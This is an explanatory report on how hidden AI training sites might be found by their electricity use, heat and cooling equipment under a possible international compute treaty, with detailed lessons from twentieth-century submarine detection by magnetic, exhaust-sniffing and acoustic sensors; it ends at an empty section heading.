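# Finding hidden AI training sites by their power, heat and water, and what submarine hunting can teach

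## What is a covert training run, and how big is the thing to be found?

A covert training run is a large AI training computation that someone carries out in secret, in breach of an international agreement that forbids it or requires permission for it. No such agreement is in force, but several groups of researchers have drafted one, and each group has had to account for cheating. Power use and heat may help reveal a hidden site. A data centre that trains a leading AI model draws as much electricity as a city and turns almost all of it into heat, which it has to release into its surroundings. Navies faced a comparable problem in the twentieth century, when they hunted unseen submarines by listening for sound in the water, testing the air for diesel fumes and measuring small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. The first step in judging whether their methods could help find hidden data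 centres is to establish what searchers would be looking for.

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine what it does with any input. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. During training, a cluster of chips feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A *training run* is the whole of this computation, and it takes weeks or months. It produces a file of weights that can be carried on a disk and used on far fewer chips than the training required, so a secret project is probably most visible while the run is still going.

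Meta's training of the largest version of its Llama 3 model gives a sense of the scale. The cluster used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Meta figures cited in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Analysts now use the H100 as a unit for comparing sites that have different chips. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, defines an *H100-equivalent* as the peak performance of one H100.

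The size of the run itself is measured in *FLOP*. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A run's FLOP count is the total number of operations it takes, while FLOP per second measures how fast they are done. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, a one followed by 25 zeros, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

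### Why agreements would limit computing

Scher and his co-authors want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until somebody knows how to do it safely, because they think the result could otherwise be human extinction. One need not share that view to see why their draft treaty counts operations. In Scher and colleagues' account two things drive AI progress, specialised chips in large numbers and better algorithms. An algorithm can fit in a researcher's head. The chips are expensive, and a frontier model needs thousands of them, so outsiders have some hope of checking a limit on computing. (The draft restricts research as well, which is much harder to police.)

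Such a limit is a *compute threshold*, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. In practice, an agreement would forbid, license or monitor activities above the threshold. The drafts that include a figure for outright prohibition set it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

A FLOP threshold is a crude measure. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Better algorithms and data also let the same number of FLOP produce a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold becomes more permissive. If negotiators lower it to keep pace, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller sites.

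States that joined the agreement would list their AI chips and data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to bring most existing capacity under monitoring. An *undeclared site* is a data centre that its owner had a duty under the agreement to report and did not. A company that keeps a new data centre secret today breaks no such duty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of ways to check compliance, warns that some actors may try to continue the forbidden work in secret during an agreement. Teague and colleagues call the facilities that would serve these actors "dark compute".

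### Whether any such agreement is in force

As of December 2026, no agreement limiting AI training runs is in force. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have talked and have agreed on other things. At a summit in September, their presidents decided to open a line of communication on AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that agreement does not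 limit training runs.

The only AI treaty that could become legally binding is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. Its purpose is to keep the use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2026), not to cap computation. It has not yet taken effect. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

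The EU also has rules for AI models, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). But that is a regional law, and a regulator with legal authority over a company can ask it for documents. Undeclared sites are a problem between states that cannot compel each other to answer. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so the duty to declare remains hypothetical, although training sites already use electricity and give off heat.

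### Chips, buildings and runs

Discussions of "finding hidden AI" often slide between three different targets: the chips, the building that holds them and the run inside it.

A chip is small, gives off no heat until someone switches it on, and can sit in a warehouse for a year, so searchers track chips mainly through factories, sales records and customs data. Knowing who bought the chips doesn't tell searchers where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. That gap overstates how well hidden the remaining chips are, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

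Physical sensing can help find the building. Running chips need power and a way to shed heat, and both leave traces outside the walls. Those traces exist whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

A training run is an activity that can begin and end without any change to the building. A declared data centre could host a forbidden run, and an undeclared one could violate the duty to report even if it did only harmless work. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. A limit on FLOP per second restricts the hardware a site may contain, while a limit on total FLOP restricts how that hardware may be used. Detecting a large undeclared site from orbit establishes the first kind of violation but gives only grounds for suspecting the second, because it is hard to tell training from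 other computing at a distance.

For the physical search, then, the object is the building. How large it must be follows from the run.

### From FLOP to megawatts

The number of chips that a run needs is

chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because of breakdowns like those in Meta's cluster.

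Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, at the upper end of the proposed thresholds, and suppose the developer wants it done in 90 days on H100s at 40% utilisation. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip therefore contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

and dividing 10^27 by that figure gives about 320,000 chips.

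The next step is to estimate *IT power*, the electricity that the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 320,000 chips need about 480 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would give 320 MW. Epoch AI puts the power of a whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses, at typically 1.3 times its IT power, so the site would draw roughly 420 to 620 MW. Epoch AI equates one gigawatt with the demand of around a million American homes, so the site would use about as much power as half a million homes, continuously for three months.

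By the same arithmetic, Meta's 54 days of training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 25 MW of IT power. The example uses about thirty times as much computing, but a run of that size is no longer extreme. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly eight times as many as the example.

A cheat could adjust every term in the formula. Stretching the run from 90 days to a year would cut the need to about 79,000 chips and 120 MW, but the site would have to stay hidden four times as long, and the model may be out of date when it is finished. Moving all the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at twice the speed, would halve the chip count again if the model still trained properly. The choice of threshold matters more than either change. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need only 3,200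 H100s and about 5 MW.

### The same building, ten times the computing

All these megawatt figures assume the H100, a chip from 2022. Newer chips do more work for each watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, tracks a Google campus in Nebraska building by building and shows how quickly the power needed for a given amount of computing changes. The last column here divides Epoch AI's power figures by its computing figures.

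| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents | IT power | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 1 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 1.98 |
| November 2024 | 2 | 88,000 | 158 MW | 1.80 |
| June 2026 | 3 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 |
| January 2028 (projected) | 4 | 503,000 | 316 MW | 0.63 |
| July 2028 (projected) | 5 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 |

Power per unit of computing has already fallen by 40% at this one site, and it is projected to have fallen by nearly 80% in a little over four years. The site average understates the change because the calculation assumes that older buildings keep their older chips. Each building accounts for 79 MW, but the first added 40,000 H100-equivalents and the fifth would add about 401,000, ten times as many for the same electricity and roughly the same heat.

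The example run needs 320,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. That fifth building would have more than enough, and could finish the run in about 72 days at the same utilisation. A run that takes around 480 MW on H100s would then fit in a single 79 MW building.

The later rows are uncertain, because the plots for buildings four and five were still empty in May 2026, and Epoch AI infers both the power and the computing from satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and assumptions about which chips Google will have. A covert developer may also have to use whatever chips it can divert or stockpile, and with old chips it would need a bigger, hotter site than Google's for the same computing. Still, newer chips clearly do more computing per megawatt, so a site's power doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. A searcher who measured a building's cooling plant correctly but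 didn't know the age of the chips inside could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of ten.

### The vocabulary of a search

The idea of looking for hidden AI work from the outside goes back at least to July 2016, when Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, in *Special projects* (2016), invited researchers to join OpenAI and work on detecting covert AI breakthroughs. They suggested watching the news, financial markets and online games.

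The terms for the physical version of that search come from military sensing. A *signature* is a measurable effect on an object's surroundings that can reveal the object, such as the warm air above a data centre's cooling towers. The *background* is everything else that produces a similar signal. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines, for example, also draw a large, steady load around the clock. A searcher who flags a smelter as a data centre has raised a *false alarm*. Almost any sensor will catch more real targets if its operator accepts weaker signals as detections, but it will also produce more false alarms. Each one takes up an analyst's time or, under a treaty, perhaps causes a diplomatic quarrel.

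Few sensors can examine a whole country closely, so searchers depend on a *cue*, which is information about where to point a sensor, such as a customs record or a remark from a construction worker. The owner can practise *active concealment*, which means deliberately suppressing or disguising the site's signatures, for instance by building underground or releasing heat into a lake.

How a state can search for a covert training run depends on what access it has. *National technical means* is the arms-control term for satellites and other methods that a state uses to check on another without its cooperation. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers and financial intelligence, and distinguish it from inspections, which need the suspected state's consent. Aircraft fall between the two because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a state can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

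A submarine has a faint signature and moves through a large, noisy background. A site for the example run has a signature of tens or hundreds of megawatts and stays in one place, but it stands among factories, warehouses and ordinary data centres that also draw power and give off heat. Do its size and fixed location make the methods of submarine hunting easier to apply on land, or is the main difficulty now identifying the source of a signal rather than detecting it?

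## How did magnetic, exhaust and sound sensors find submarines?

Submarine hunters had to detect a signal and identify its source, and they rarely managed both with one instrument. During the Cold War, a seabed listening array could show that a submarine was somewhere in a large area of ocean. An aircraft then had to fly there, locate the submarine and confirm that the target wasn't a wreck or a cargo ship. The aircraft's magnetic, exhaust and sound sensors differed greatly in range and in how easily submarine designers could defeat them.

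### The magnetism of a steel hull

The Earth's magnetic field is typically about 50,000 nanotesla. It magnetises a submarine's steel hull, which adds a small field of its own, so the total strength near the submarine differs slightly from that over empty sea. A *magnetic anomaly detector*, or MAD, measures this difference from an aircraft. According to a training report by the U.S. Naval Oceanographic Office (1969), the Gulf Research and Development Corporation perfected an airborne magnetometer for oil and mineral prospecting in 1941, but the US National Defense Research Committee took it over for submarine hunting before anyone could use it for that purpose.

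From far enough away, the submarine's field looks like that of a small bar magnet, which physicists call a dipole. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the standard formula:

B = (μ₀ ÷ 4π) × [3(m · r̂)r̂ − m] ÷ r³

Here B is the field at the sensor, m is the submarine's *magnetic moment* (how strong a magnet it is, and in which direction), and r is the distance between them. r̂ is an arrow of length one that points from the submarine to the sensor, and μ₀ ÷ 4π is a constant, 10^-7 in standard units. The part in square brackets varies with direction but not with distance, and its size ranges from m at the side of the magnet to 2m off its ends. Distance has a much larger effect because r is cubed, so a sensor at twice the distance receives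 one eighth of the signal. According to *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (2025), the formula is a fair approximation beyond about three times the target's length, which is about 300 metres for a 100-metre boat.

Schluckebier (1984), in *A Comparison of Three Magnetic Anomaly Detection (MAD) Models*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, took as its standard case a 4,000-ton submarine with a moment of 6.35 × 10^5 ampere-square metres. Putting that moment into the formula, with the sensor at the side of the magnet, gives these values:

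| Distance | Submarine's field | Share of the Earth's field |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 7.9 nanotesla | 1 part in 6,300 |
| 400 m | 0.99 nanotesla | 1 part in 50,000 |
| 800 m | 0.12 nanotesla | 1 part in 400,000 |
| 1,600 m | 0.016 nanotesla | 1 part in 3.2 million |

According to *Anomaly Strength*, a page from a US Navy training manual, a detector must be able to register a distortion of about one part in 60,000. This submarine would produce a distortion that size roughly 420 metres away.

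Schluckebier reached a similar figure by starting from the noise. In the simplest of the thesis's three models, a human operator watches a pen trace and notices half of the submarines whose signal is three times as large as the noise, at a cost of three false alarms an hour. With noise of 0.4 nanotesla, the signal has to reach 1.2 nanotesla, and the detection range is

r = (10^-7 × 6.35 × 10^5 ÷ 1.2 × 10^-9)^(1/3) ≈ 376 metres

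This distance is measured in a straight line from the aircraft to the submarine, so it includes both altitude and depth. Even when an aircraft flying 100 metres above the waves passes directly over a submarine 300 metres down, the two are 400 metres apart, and in this model the operator would miss the submarine more often than not.

Better instruments extend the range only slowly, because it grows with the cube root of sensitivity. A detector that can pick out a signal eight times weaker has only twice the range, or 752 metres in this example. When Schluckebier cut the noise to a tenth, the range rose from 375 to 807 metres. Similarly, increasing the submarine's size eightfold, from 1,000 to 8,000 tons, only doubled the range, from 236 to 472 metres.

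This has changed little in forty years of development. CAE, a Canadian company that makes magnetic detectors for the US Navy, claims a range of 1,200 metres for its current model, according to Coy. The most sensitive magnetometers, superconducting devices that hospitals use to measure the brain's magnetic field, can register about 0.0001 nanotesla. Coy calculates that they could detect a submarine with a magnetic moment of a million ampere-square metres from about 10 kilometres away, but this leaves out natural noise and the aircraft's own magnetism. Coy cites a test of an airborne superconducting detector in which random fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained after noise suppression. With that value, the same formula gives a range of less than 3 kilometres.

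### Wrecks, seamounts and the Strait of Gibraltar

Many things besides submarines disturb the magnetic field, including rock on the seabed. The U.S. Naval Oceanographic Office describes a flight over a seamount, an extinct underwater volcano, off New England. The pen trace moved by up to 4.5 nanotesla, although the rock lay under about 4,000 metres of water. In another example, a surfaced submarine gave 4 nanotesla when the aircraft was about 150 metres above it, and only 1.6 when the aircraft flew 120 metres to one side. In the shallow Gulf of Maine, a small patch of magnetic rock sent the pen off the scale, and the aircraft could not have detected a submarine there.

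Filters helped with some of this. At 180 knots, an aircraft crosses the recognisable part of a submarine's field in about ten seconds, so engineers built a filter that passed changes on that timescale and blocked slower and faster ones. Airships flew more slowly and needed a different filter. Maps helped too, because magnetic rock stays in place and a crew with a chart knew where to expect trouble. Magnetic storms, which the Sun causes, were harder to plan for. They disturbed the field moderately or severely for 14% of hours in 1961 and 3% in 1965. Some crews switched off working detectors during storms because they thought the equipment had failed.

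Wrecks were a worse problem early in the war, because a sunken ship is also a large piece of steel. American airship crews wasted time and weapons on old wrecks, according to *Air Anti-Submarine Warfare* (1999), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The crews needed a second sensor to check what the first had found, so the US Navy revived a shelved project for a floating microphone, the sonobuoy.

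The magnetic detector had a range of only a few hundred metres, so it was nearly useless for searching open ocean, but aircraft could use it to patrol a narrow passage. In January 1944 a US Navy squadron, VP-63, began patrolling the Strait of Gibraltar, about 14 kilometres wide at its narrowest, in Catalina flying boats with magnetic detectors. In February the squadron detected the German submarine U-761 as it tried to cross. The Catalinas attacked with rockets that fired backwards, because the signal appeared only after the aircraft had flown over the target. Other aircraft and two ships helped to sink the submarine. FAS credits the patrols with closing the strait to submarines by day. The Oceanographic Office reports several sinkings that began with a magnetic contact, and says that these discouraged the Germans from using the strait.

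Aircraft at Gibraltar had only a small area to search, because any submarine bound for the Mediterranean had to pass through the strait. Elsewhere, crews used the magnetic detector at the end of a hunt, when its short range became useful. A signal meant that the submarine was almost directly below, which a crew needs to know before dropping a torpedo.

One approach is to use many detectors instead of one good one. Pardue (1990), in *A computer simulation of a MAD buoy field*, modelled magnetic detectors on buoys and assumed ranges from 155 metres for the weakest detectable target to 610 metres for the strongest. Coy cites an estimate that detecting submarines anywhere in the oceans would take about a million floating detectors, even if each had a range of 10 kilometres.

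Navies had several ways to reduce a submarine's magnetism. Deperming removes most of the permanent magnetism that a steel hull builds up over time, though it returns within months. The rest of the hull's magnetism depends on heading, because the Earth's field magnetises a long hull most strongly when the hull lies along it. In one of Schluckebier's models, turning from a northerly course to an easterly one shortened the average detection range from 741 to 545 metres. The Soviet Union built some submarines of titanium, which is barely magnetic. But detection range varies with the cube root of the magnetic moment, so removing seven eighths of the moment would only halve the range, and for most navies it was cheaper to dive deeper.

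### Diesel fumes over the sea

Before nuclear propulsion, submarines ran on batteries under water and had to surface regularly to recharge them, because their diesel engines needed air. On the surface, lookouts and radar could spot them. In 1943, Germany developed the snorkel, a pipe that let a submarine draw in air and expel exhaust while its hull stayed just below the surface (Holler, 2014, *The Evolution of the Sonobuoy*). The pipe was hard to spot, even with radar, but the exhaust still drifted downwind.

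The US Navy built an instrument to find that trail, which *Operation Snoopy* (Kirby, 2007) describes in the *Army Chemical Review*. A low-flying aircraft drew air through a damp felt filter into a chamber at regular intervals. The chamber then expanded, which lowered the pressure and temperature of the moist air inside. Water vapour condenses most easily on small particles, so air that contained exhaust formed a denser fog than clean air. The instrument measured the fog electrically to count the particles. When the count rose, the crew flew upwind in a zigzag, crossing the trail repeatedly. According to FAS, they marked each detection on a chart and corrected for the wind to estimate where the smoke came from. Britain's Royal Air Force had its own diesel-fume detector, Autolycus, on its Shackleton patrol aircraft.

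The sniffer's range depended on the wind, which carried a plume to the aircraft but also diluted it. In steady wind over an empty sea, crews could follow a trail to a submarine well beyond the range of a magnetic detector. But the sniffer counted particles, which freighter engines also produce. On busy shipping routes, crews often couldn't make out separate trails, and sometimes they followed one for hours and found a cargo ship. According to Kirby, the sniffer had a bad reputation among crews, although the Navy kept it well into the 1970s. Its best-known success came during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a Neptune patrol aircraft used it to find a Soviet submarine. Kirby's evidence is an interview with a former Neptune pilot, who said the crew turned to the sniffer because everything else on the aircraft had broken.

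A nuclear submarine gives a sniffer no exhaust to detect, and because its reactor needs no air, it does not have to raise a snorkel to run its engines. The Soviet Union completed its first nuclear submarine in 1957. A sniffer could still find diesel submarines, such as the Soviet ones off Cuba in 1962, but no improvement to the instrument could have made it work against nuclear ones.

### The people sniffer in Vietnam

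The fume detector is the only submarine sensor here that an army later adapted to search for hidden people and camps on land, so its record there is directly relevant to finding a hidden site by its emissions. In 1965 General Electric developed a version for the US Army's Chemical Corps to find enemy soldiers under jungle cover. The instrument combined ammonia from human sweat with hydrochloric acid to make fine particles of ammonium chloride, which it counted in a cloud chamber like the Navy's.

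The first model was a backpack with an air intake at the end of a rifle. It detected the soldiers who carried it as well as the enemy, and it ticked loudly, which was a problem when walking towards a possible ambush. The second model flew in a helicopter about 15 metres above the trees, across the wind, in strips some 90 metres wide. The operator established a background level and then reported readings that rose above it. Two gunships usually flew behind the helicopter.

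The device worked best in winds below 16 kilometres an hour, away from smoke and vehicle exhaust, and in the rainy season, when rain had washed the background out of the air. The best time to use it was early morning over flat land and midday over jungle. Even a correct detection could be out of date, because the emissions hung in the air for many hours and an abandoned camp gave the same reading as an occupied one.

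North Vietnamese and Vietcong troops soon recognised the flights. They held their fire, hung up buckets of mud mixed with urine, and lit fires to create false readings. In response, the Americans fitted helicopters with fake spray bars to make them look like aircraft on herbicide missions. Those aircraft usually drew gunfire, which gave off fumes that the sensor could detect.

The Army rated the sniffer as the second most reliable way to find enemy troops, after seeing them. Kirby describes a mission in which it confirmed the presence of two North Vietnamese divisions, which aerial photographs and infrared images had already suggested. American and South Vietnamese forces then evacuated the area. In 1967, the Army's scientific advisory panel sent John Baldeschwieler, a Stanford scientist, to Vietnam, where he ran what Kirby reports were the first tests on known releases of ammonia. The airborne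 sniffer responded to the ammonia at random, though it did respond to smoke, such as that from cooking fires. The Army still made the device standard equipment in 1970.

The controlled test deserves more weight than the Army's rating. Crews trusted the sniffer because troops often found bodies and destroyed bunkers where it had given a reading, but in an area full of enemy soldiers, even random readings would often be followed by such finds. Nobody seems to have counted how often it gave readings over empty jungle. Any method for finding data centres by their heat or fumes needs the same kind of controlled test, on sites whose contents the tester already knows, including some without a data centre.

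### Listening for machinery

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, and for most of the past century it has been the main way to find a submerged submarine. The sonobuoy, a small floating device dropped from an aircraft, let aircrews listen for submarines. It lowers a microphone into the water on a cable and sends the sound back by radio. In the first demonstration, in March 1942, an airship crew off Connecticut used sonobuoys to hear a submerged submarine's propellers up to about 5 kilometres away, more than ten times the range of Schluckebier's magnetic detector.

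The wartime buoy could detect a submarine's sound but not its direction, so crews laid several in a pattern. In the usual pattern, as Holler describes it, the aircraft dropped a buoy coded purple on the suspected position. It then flew a cloverleaf, passing over the centre each time, to place four more about 3 kilometres away on different sides. This took around 13 minutes. The operator tuned in to each buoy in turn and compared the loudness of the propeller, which was greatest at the buoy nearest the submarine.

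By the 1950s engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had a more exact method, which used the difference in arrival time at two buoys. If θ is the angle between the line joining the buoys and the direction of the submarine, then for a distant target

cos θ = (speed of sound × delay) ÷ distance between the buoys

Suppose the buoys are 300 metres apart and the sound reaches one of them 0.1 seconds before the other. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so the difference in path is 150 metres. That is half the distance between the buoys, so cos θ is 0.5 and the submarine lies at 60 degrees to the line joining them. It could be on either side of that line. A second pair of buoys shows which side, and the submarine is where the two bearings cross. The method worked, but it was slow, and a diesel submarine had often finished snorkelling and gone quiet before the aircraft had placed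 all four buoys. Later buoys contained directional microphones and a compass, so a single buoy could give a bearing. The US Navy's standard model of this kind went into production in 1969.

The detection range increased most when operators began listening for steady tones. A propeller and the machinery that drives it produce these tones by repeating the same motion many times a second. For example, a five-bladed propeller that turns twice a second produces a tone at 10 hertz. Background noise from waves and distant ships is spread over many frequencies, whereas a tone's energy is concentrated at one. Narrowing the analysed band from 100 hertz to 0.1 hertz therefore cuts the noise to roughly a thousandth while keeping the whole tone. This *narrowband* analysis can recover a signal far too faint for a human ear to pick out.

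Tones also help to identify the source. The turbines and propellers of the first Soviet nuclear submarines, the Hotel, Echo and November classes, produced a recognisable set of tones. When a boat speeds up, its turbine and propeller both turn faster, but the gears between them keep the ratio between their tones the same. An analyst who knew the ratios could therefore recognise the class at any speed. The magnetic detector and exhaust sniffer detected only the presence of steel or smoke, so the crew had to identify the source by other means.

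All of these buoys were *passive*, meaning they only listened. An *active* sonobuoy sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, so it can find a silent submarine, but the pulse can also alert the submarine that somebody is looking for it. The US Navy's first production active model, introduced in 1961, had a reliable range of about 2.3 kilometres. It also measured the Doppler effect, the change in pitch of an echo from a moving object, so operators could tell a moving submarine from a rock or a wreck.

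### What quieter submarines did to the range

For more than two decades the United States had a large advantage because its submarines were quiet and Soviet ones were loud. The Soviet Navy learned how loud its submarines were from John Walker and Jerry Whitworth, two American naval men who spied for it, and began making them quieter. Designers balanced rotating parts, put machinery on flexible mounts, and covered hulls with rubbery tiles that muffled noise from inside and absorbed sonar pulses from outside. They also used large, slow propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian one, illegally sold a Leningrad shipyard the machine tools to make these propellers more precisely. According to Holler, these changes together reduced the noise steeply.

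Holler gives no ranges from before and after quieting, but the physics explains why weakening a submarine's signal shortens acoustic range more than magnetic range. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so a submarine that produces a tenth of the sound pressure can be heard only a tenth as far away. This is only a guide, because the real ocean bends and traps sound. A tenfold cut in magnetic moment would reduce the magnetic range by slightly more than half. Acoustic sensors also had much longer ranges to begin with, so they lost more distance as well as a larger share of their range.

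The searchers recovered part of the loss by reducing the background noise their buoys picked up. Noise from distant ships reaches a buoy mostly from the horizontal, so in the late 1970s the US Navy began developing a buoy with a vertical string of microphones that was less sensitive in that direction. It improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 to 15 decibels, which would multiply the detection range by three to six if sound spread evenly in all directions. The Navy also returned to active sonar. Modern diesel-electric submarines are even harder to detect when they run on batteries near a coast, where the water is shallow and noisy. Shannon and Moser (2014), in *A History of U.S. Navy Periscope Detection Radar*, rate acoustic search of a wide area for these submarines as relatively poor, and recommend using radar to find the periscopes and masts they still have to raise.

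### Cue, localise, confirm

A sensor that reaches a few kilometres cannot search an ocean, so aircraft needed cues about where to look. The sinking of the Japanese submarine I-52 in June 1944 shows how this worked. Decoded radio messages had let the Allies follow its voyage from Asia, and they sent the escort carrier USS Bogue to hunt it in the Atlantic. One of the carrier's aircraft found it on the surface at night, lit it with a flare and dropped bombs. When the submarine dived, the aircrew laid the five-buoy pattern, worked out its position from the loudness at each buoy, and released a torpedo that homed in on sound. Another aircraft picked up the propeller noise again and dropped a second torpedo. The buoys went silent after an explosion, but proof of the sinking came only the next morning, when one of the carrier's escorts found raw rubber, silk and human remains floating in the area.

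During the Cold War, the United States built the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), which could supply such cues from sound alone. It consisted of lines of microphones on the deep seabed, connected by cable to stations on shore. Bell Labs began the project in 1950. SOSUS used a layer of deep water in which sound travels more slowly than in the water above and below. Sound that starts in this layer keeps bending back towards it, so it loses little energy to the surface or the seabed and can travel very long distances. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, the system succeeded because propellers and hull-mounted machinery produced steady tones loud enough for large arrays to follow across an ocean.

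Each SOSUS station supplied a bearing, and the area where bearings from several stations crossed probably contained a submarine. Patrol aircraft flew there and laid sonobuoys to *localise* the target, which means narrowing the area down to a position. A magnetic detector could *confirm* the contact at close range. According to Howard (2011), in *Fixed Sonar Systems*, the arrays were valuable because they let the Navy place its forces well in advance to track submarines in transit.

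Accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis differ on how precise the SOSUS cues were. The Naval Submarine League article says Neptune aircraft used SOSUS data to broadcast the exact locations of Soviet submarines over open radio. According to Holler, SOSUS detected the Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but American forces could not establish a track on any of them. They found all four of the diesel submarines bound for Cuba only later, when the boats were snorkelling, and aircraft made three of the four finds. Holler's version fits better with how SOSUS worked, since bearings crossed over hundreds of kilometres give an area rather than a point. Much work remained after a cue, and American forces spent 2,889 hours on submarine contacts over 23 days.

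The order of the steps depended on each sensor's cost and range. A seabed array watched a huge area all the time but located a submarine only roughly. Sonobuoys lasted a few hours each and covered a few kilometres, so crews needed an area to search before using them. The magnetic detector covered a very small area, but anything that set it off had to be very close and made of steel or magnetic rock. Because each sensor responded to a different physical effect, something that caused a false alarm in one was unlikely to cause one in the next. For example, the magnetic detector would not respond to a noisy whale, and sonobuoys would not pick up propeller noise from a wreck.

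### The conditions behind each success

None of these sensors worked everywhere, and Shannon and Moser conclude that no single one can detect a submarine in all the ways it may operate. The magnetic detector worked at Gibraltar because the strait forced submarines to pass close to it, and in later hunts because another sensor had already brought the aircraft close. It also needed a seabed without much magnetic rock. The exhaust sniffer needed a running diesel engine, a steady wind and few other ships. The passive arrays needed the opponent's submarines to be loud, and they stayed loud only until the opponent discovered the problem and paid to fix it.

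Near Cuba, American aircraft and ships stayed above Soviet diesel submarines and waited. The submarines could remain deep and silent only until their batteries ran down, and then they had to surface. Quieter machinery would not have helped them, because they needed another source of energy, which a nuclear reactor would have provided. A computing site has no comparable way to escape its need for electricity, although its owner may be able to change where the power comes from and where the heat goes.

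## Can satellites recognise an AI data centre from its buildings and cooling equipment?

An owner who runs 100 MW of chips needs equipment that can move about 100 MW of heat outdoors. Equipment on that scale rarely fits inside, so it stands around the building or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. (A substation is where transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid.)

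Many factories have a substation and many hospitals have backup generators, so neither feature is enough to identify a data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible to watch data centre construction from orbit. But they warn that analysts may struggle to tell the finished buildings from other industrial ones, and suggest that cooling may be the key difference.

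### Fans, boxes and pixels

A *cooling tower* is a large open box in which warm water from the building trickles down while a fan draws air past it. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. From above, towers look like rectangular blocks with a few very large circular openings. An *air-cooled chiller* works more like a household air conditioner. A refrigerant carries heat to a coil, and many small fans blow air across the coil. From above, the chiller looks like a shipping container with a grid of dots on top. At OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each chiller has 24 fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so satellite images show only the towers that serve them.

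Backup generators are also long boxes in rows, but without fans on top. An American substation looks like a grey slab covered with metal frames and cables, whereas Chinese operators often enclose theirs in a building. The computing halls are large, with flat, pale roofs, like warehouses. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of this size with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

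How much of this an analyst can see depends on how much ground each pixel covers. The table compares a 5.5-metre cooling tower fan, the size at one Google site, with a 1-metre fan, a plausible size for a chiller's fan.

| Pixel size | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan | Pixels across a 1 m fan | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.6 | 0.1 | Cleared land, new roofs |
| 50 cm | 11 | 2 | Halls, substations, generators, cooling towers |
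| 30 cm | 18 | 3 | Many of the small fans on chillers |

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the same places frequently and provide the 10-metre images free. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell sharper images. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one set of images of the whole country would cost about $144 million even at the lowest price. A government with its own satellites would not pay that, but someone would still have to examine the images, and cloud would hide part of the ground.

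### From a news story to a megawatt figure

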